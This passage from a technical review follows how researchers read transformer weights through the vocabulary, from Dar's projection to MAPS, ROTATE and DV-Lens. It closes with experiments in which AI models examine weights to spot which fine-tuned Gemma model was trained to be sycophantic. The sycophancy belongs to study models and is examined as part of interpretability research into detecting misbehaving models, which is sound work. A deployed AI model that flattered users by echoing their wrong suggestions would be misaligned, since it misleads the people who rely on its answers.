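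With 25,000 test reviews, 70% is far too high to be luck, so the translation sometimes preserves information about sentiment. But the failures are evidence against the idea that both models operate in one space, since a translation through such a space should work every time. The matrix E_A E_B⁺ is the same in every run, so the seeds presumably changed the fine-tuning of GPT-2 base. If so, whether stitching works depends on random variation in that training. The successes also came from the top layers, where hidden states are already close to word predictions, so they provide little evidence about the middle of the network.

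The 70% would have been easier to interpret alongside the accuracy of the fine-tuned GPT-2 base on its own, which would show how much the translation loses. Another useful comparison would have been the accuracy of a simple classifier that uses only the words GPT-2 medium predicts after the review. Dar concedes in the post that stitching "does not work as smoothly as expected" and thinks further research would probably fix this.

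### From a theory to a framework

In the first version, from September 2022, Dar and colleagues present "a theoretical analysis" and "ample evidence for its validity". In the final version, from December 2023, they instead present "a conceptual framework" with "diverse evidence to support our argument", and add in the abstract that they focus mostly on GPT-2. The new wording suits the results better, since the derivation does not show that the lists have meaning and some experiments went against it.

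The main results are the same in both versions, including the three successful runs out of 11 and the counts for fine-tuned weights, so new failures do not explain the change. The final version describes the fine-tuning result more exactly, naming the four parameter groups that show the pattern and the two that do not, where the first version says "almost all parameter groups" show it. The final version also adds examples from GPT-2 base and GPT-2 large, and states explicitly that the framework requires a linear output layer.

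Both versions list as limitations that the vocabulary may not capture everything a weight does and that a better substitute for the inverse may exist. The first also includes that a single matrix multiplication may not be enough for some models. The final version adds the focus on GPT-2 and the possibility that some weights link words because of stereotypes in the training text. Neither list includes the hand-picked heads, the filter on feed-forward examples or the unreliable stitching, all of which the paper reports elsewhere.

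Dar's November 2022 post was already more modest than the abstract of the paper's first version. In the post, Dar wrote "we do not expect our method to be bulletproof" and called the work a first step.

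## How later work tested and changed the method, 2023 to 2026

### Dar's later work

The 2022 experiments had no control with random or untrained weights. Such a control is central to *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023), on which Dar is the last author. The paper studied in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Dai and colleagues had argued that this works much like fine-tuning the model on the same examples. Part of their evidence was a measure of whether the prompt examples and the fine-tuning change the attention layers' outputs in similar directions.

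Deutch and colleagues applied a corrected version of this measure to a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters and to untrained ones. On four of five datasets, the completely untrained model scored at least as high as the trained one (0.09 against 0.05 on one of them), even though an untrained model can't learn from examples in a prompt. The trained model's score is therefore little evidence that in-context learning is a form of fine-tuning. A second measure, which compares changes in attention scores, gave a less clear result, with the trained model scoring higher on three of the five datasets, once by 0.31 to 0.05.

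The correction was necessary because the original measure rescales each output vector to length one before computing the change. Let z be the output without examples, and let r and r′ be two random updates at right angles to z and to each other, each with squared length 3‖z‖². Both z + r and z + r′ are then twice as long as z, so the first change becomes

(z + r)/(2‖z‖) − z/‖z‖ = (r − z)/(2‖z‖),

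and the second has the same form with r′. Both now contain −z, which gives them a cosine similarity of 1/4, even though r and r′ have nothing in common.

Ordinary fine-tuning updates each layer using gradients from later layers, but when a model processes a prompt, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones. Deutch and colleagues therefore also tried a variant of fine-tuning that projects each layer's output onto the vocabulary and trains that layer alone to predict the next word. This raised the average similarity to in-context learning from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

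### Scoring every head

Dar and colleagues had printed word pairs for hand-picked heads, so nobody knew how many heads could be read this way. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) instead start from a relation, such as country to capital, and score every head in the model on it. They thank Dar, among others, for help with analysis and feedback.

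Their method, MAPS, also covers models that have one table for input words, E, and another for output scores, U. In such a model, EᵀW_VO E would read the head's output with the wrong table. Elhelo and Geva use a form that Elhage and colleagues had suggested:

M = EᵀW_VO U.

When a model has separate input and output embedding tables, the analyst must decide whether the attended item represents an input word or a prediction. GPT-2 did not require this choice because it uses one table for both. MAPS treats the item as an input word.

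To score a head on a relation, Elhelo and Geva take a list of word pairs (s, t) that express it, such as (France, Paris). The score is the share of pairs for which t is among the k highest-scoring items in the row of M for s. For most relations, k is 10, or 25 in the Llama 3.1 models, which have a larger vocabulary. They count a head as implementing the relation if it scores at least 15%, a threshold they chose after looking at randomly initialised heads. The same test on −M finds heads that suppress the target word, which would not show up in a list of the highest-scoring pairs. In the models they examined, 20% to 36% of the classified heads suppressed at least one relation.

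Ranking within a row also solves part of the problem with long embedding vectors. If France's input vector were ten times longer, every score in its row would be ten times higher, and Paris would keep its rank. But target words with long output vectors still have an advantage.

The study covers 20 relations, including word to first letter, adjective to comparative, and English to French. The six models are GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, two sizes of Pythia and two sizes of Llama 3.1, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

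Elhelo and Geva first checked the scores against running models. They used prompts such as "This is a document about England" and projected each head's output onto the vocabulary to see whether the expected word was near the top. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores from the weights correlated with those from the running heads at 0.85 for country to capital and 0.95 for copying names, but the correlation was much lower for some relations, such as 0.36 for word to last letter. This is good evidence that an input embedding can stand in for the hidden state a head receives. It is weaker evidence on whether the output words matter to the model, because both scores use U to read the output.

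Removing heads tests that more directly. Elhelo and Geva set the outputs of a relation's highest-scoring heads to zero and asked the model questions that depend on the relation. For comparison, they removed equally many random heads. These are some of the results for Pythia 12B:

| Relation | Accuracy with all heads | Relation's heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% |
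| Year to following year | 92% | 0% | 87% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% |
| Copying names | 100% | 24% | 100% |
| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% |

Removing the country-to-capital heads barely changed accuracy on tasks for other relations, which went from 89% to 90%. Removing the heads for comparatives lowered accuracy on other tasks from 92% to 63%, so those heads were less specialised. In Llama 3.1 the effects were often smaller, though still larger than in both comparisons for 9 of 11 relations. The test shows that MAPS finds heads the model needs. Because it allows the removal of up to 150 heads in Pythia 12B, it does not show that every head on the list does what its score suggests.

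A predefined list of relations will miss anything that nobody thought to include. For the open-ended question of what a given head does, Elhelo and Geva object that a few attended items, or items with long embedding vectors, can dominate Dar's top-scoring pairs. They instead find the items t that the head amplifies most relative to their length,

σ_t = ‖e_t W_VO‖ / ‖e_t‖,

where e_t is the item's input embedding, and look at the top five outputs for each of the 30 highest. In GPT-2 xl, the pairs found this way had almost nothing in common with the top-scoring pairs. The average overlap, as a share of all distinct pairs in the two sets, was 0.01.

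They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, these lists for 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B and asked it to describe any pattern. It found a pattern, such as "day" to "month" and "month" to "year", in 62% of heads. The share was 60% to 96% in the middle and upper layers but 20% to 60% in the early and last ones. People who checked a sample agreed with GPT-4o in 80% of cases about whether there was a pattern, so 62% is a rough estimate, though still far more informative than 12 chosen examples.

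MAPS leaves out the query-key matrix, for which Dar's projection is least reliable. Elhelo and Geva also expect MAPS to miss idioms and anything that depends on position.

### Neurons that mix concepts

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and its word list then mixes them or shows only the strongest one. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, propose ROTATE, which searches near a neuron's weight vector for directions with a clearer meaning. The search uses only the weights.

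ROTATE relies on kurtosis, a measure of how much of a distribution's variation comes from extreme values. For the scores z of a weight vector over e vocabulary items, with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

Kurt(z) = (1/e) Σ (zᵢ − μ)⁴ / σ⁴.

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Changing 50 out of 50,000 scores from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 to 10 raises the kurtosis to about 11. A vector that strongly affects a few words and barely affects the rest therefore has high kurtosis, whereas the scores of a vector that mixes many concepts look closer to normal.

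High kurtosis doesn't guarantee that the few words are related. Avrahamy and colleagues therefore checked kurtosis against neurons that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts. The median kurtosis of these neurons was higher than that of 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. Kurtosis also rises sharply early in training, which suggests the model learns this structure.

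Given a weight vector w, ROTATE looks for a vector v = wR that minimises

L = −λ log(1 + Kurt(vU)) + 1 − cos(w, v).

The first term rewards high kurtosis, the rest penalises moving away from w, and λ sets the balance between them. Without the penalty, the search could end at a readable direction unrelated to the neuron. The matrix R has the form I − 2hᵀh/‖h‖², where h is a row of d numbers that the search adjusts. This is a reflection, not a rotation, but a single reflection can turn w into any other vector of the same length, so the search can still reach every vector that a rotation could.

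Each search gives one direction, which Avrahamy and colleagues call a vocabulary channel. Repeating the search would usually find the same direction, so after each run ROTATE masks the tokens whose scores lie more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean. These tokens no longer count towards kurtosis, and the next run has to find a different group. ROTATE also masks "glitch tokens", rare tokens with badly trained embeddings that would otherwise attract the search. After 50 runs, the channels together could reconstruct the original vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

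Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. Each neuron in these models' gated feed-forward modules has two input vectors instead of one key. The test used the gate vector, which largely controls whether the neuron fires. A language model described each channel from its top 50 words and from texts that matched it, then wrote 40 new texts that fitted the description and 40 that did not. A channel passed if the neuron fired significantly more strongly on the fitting texts.

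Avrahamy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders for comparison, which are separate networks trained to break hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They matched each neuron with the features closest to its weights and tried two ways of describing them.

| Share that passed | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
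| ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Better of two autoencoder baselines | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Chance | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

Across both ways of describing the features, the autoencoders scored 0.33 to 0.49. ROTATE has some advantage in this comparison because it works on the neuron itself, while the autoencoders learned from the residual stream. More than half of ROTATE's channels in Gemma still failed. The search needs no data, but the descriptions also drew on example texts, so the scores don't come from reading weights alone.

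The most important comparison for Dar's method is with a simpler baseline. Avrahamy and colleagues took the top words of the raw projection, masked them, took the next ones, and so on. In Gemma, these groups scored at or below chance, so reading further down a neuron's list is not enough to separate its concepts. But because the baseline tests a whole series of groups, this result does not show that the first group is meaningless.

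ROTATE projects the gate vectors with the output table U, even in Llama, where the input table is different. It therefore treats a neuron as responding to predictions, whereas MAPS treats a head as responding to input words. Avrahamy and colleagues chose later layers in Llama because hidden states there are closer to the output table. In Gemma, which uses the same table for input and output, they also tested layer 4.

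### What later layers do to a weight's effect

Direct projection captures only part of a feed-forward value's effect on the output. It accounts for the value that the residual stream carries directly to the output table, but not for how that value changes the input to every later layer and therefore what those layers add.

The two-dimensional model with France = (1, 0) and Paris = (0, 1) illustrates the difference. Suppose a neuron's value is v = (1, 0), so direct projection ranks "France" first. If a later head with the country-to-capital matrix W_VO attends only to the same position, it adds vW_VO = (0, 1). The total change in the hidden state is then v(I + W_VO) = (1, 1), so "France" and "Paris" tie for first place.

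In *DV-Lens*, Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026) generalise this calculation. For each text, they compute a matrix of derivatives, J, which describes how a small change in a module's output changes the model's final, normalised hidden state. A weight vector v changes the output scores in proportion to vJU. Direct projection, vU, is the special case in which J is the identity matrix. J includes the final layer normalisation, which Dar's projection of weights leaves out, and the method does not assume that all layers share a basis.

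In a real model, J depends on the text because attention and the nonlinear functions do. Cui and colleagues average J over a fixed set of prompts, using 2,000 in an analysis of 48 models. DV-Lens therefore still needs inputs, and it also needs gradients. Dar wanted to avoid both. After estimating the average once for a module, a researcher can use it to read all of that module's weights. But the readings may change with the choice of prompts, which was Dar's other objection to methods that depend on inputs.

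To check the readings, Cui and colleagues made small changes along weight directions in nine models and measured how the output scores moved. DV-Lens correctly predicted whether a score would rise or fall for 98% of the scores, but a derivative should predict such small changes well. On a stricter measure, it identified an average of 41% of the 32 most promoted and 32 most suppressed words, rising from 21% in the earliest layers tested to 67% in the latest. The share was 57% for feed-forward weights and 21% for attention keys. Short word lists are therefore often wrong about which words change most, especially in early layers.

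They also edited weights to change answers about ten factual concepts. When they edited up to 5% of the weight columns across all modules, removing a concept succeeded in 61 of the 66 cases that the original model had answered correctly. Replacing one concept with another succeeded in only 23 of 66. Replacement is the more demanding test, because many kinds of damage can make a model lose a correct answer.

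The main experiments compare DV-Lens with random directions and with measured changes in output, but they don't compare its word lists with those from direct projection, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Many of the lists are still hard to read. In Mistral-7B, one group of weights had variants of "field" at one end and "complete" at the other, while other groups contained mostly word fragments.

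DV-Lens estimates how a change in a head's queries or keys would affect the final prediction, while Dar's query-key table is meant to show which words attend to which. The table would need a correction for how earlier layers changed the hidden states, but DV-Lens corrects only for the effects of later layers.

### Language models as readers of weights

All of these methods fix the calculation in advance. A recent alternative is to give the weights to a language model and let it decide what to calculate. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to do this. After they split the calculation into steps, it simulated unseen small transformers with 99% accuracy. An earlier version had stalled at 45% because it had learned a shortcut that ignored the weight matrices. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*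 (2026) points out that a specially trained model's success isn't evidence that a general-purpose model can do the same.

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, tried this with a general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. From 17,253 weights printed as text, and without tools, Astra correctly identified a network that plays the video game Breakout. On a task closer to practical uses of interpretability, it could not tell from the weights which of two fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, was sycophantic (agreed with users even when they were wrong). Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, counts 0 correct answers in 4 attempts. When Astra could also see attention patterns on prompts it had written, it identified the sycophantic model in all three pairs.

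Kundu repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and three new pairs of Gemma models. Both models in a pair trained on the same questions, and each question included a tentative suggestion from the user. One model learned to give the correct answer and the other to repeat the suggestion. Claude received the weights of both, along with their shared embedding table and vocabulary. It could run calculations on these but could not run the models. It picked the sycophantic model in all six attempts.

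According to Kundu, Claude first found that it couldn't tell which model was which from the size of the weight differences. It then projected the value-output matrices of each model's heads onto the vocabulary and measured how strongly each head copied answer labels, such as "A" or "3", compared with random items. In one model of each pair, heads in the last few layers copied labels much more strongly. Claude reasoned that a sycophantic model has to read the user's suggested label and repeat it.

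Elhage and colleagues introduced this kind of head table, and Kundu cites them, not Dar. Claude compared two sets of projected heads rather than projecting the changes in the weights, which Dar and colleagues had done with a fine-tuned GPT-2. The result therefore doesn't test that procedure.

Six out of six also overstates the evidence. Claude tried each pair twice and named the same head both times, so there are only three independent successes, which guessing would produce one time in eight. Half of the training questions used answer labels, which made the sycophants' copying unusually easy to find. Claude needed the embedding table to make this comparison. Kundu supplied it, and does not know whether Astra had it. The heads that Claude named also failed Kundu's check for much stronger attention to the user's suggestion. That check can't settle whether the heads copy labels, and Kundu did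 not test this by removing the heads.

Kundu also gave Claude the middle layers of three small language models without their embedding tables. The models were trained on Python code, Japanese in Roman letters, and English. Claude included the main copying head among its answers in all 15 attempts, using only products of weight matrices. But when asked what text the model was trained on, it answered "English" every time. Astra had named the right language in all six attempts in a similar test, so the missing embedding tables do not fully explain Claude's failure.
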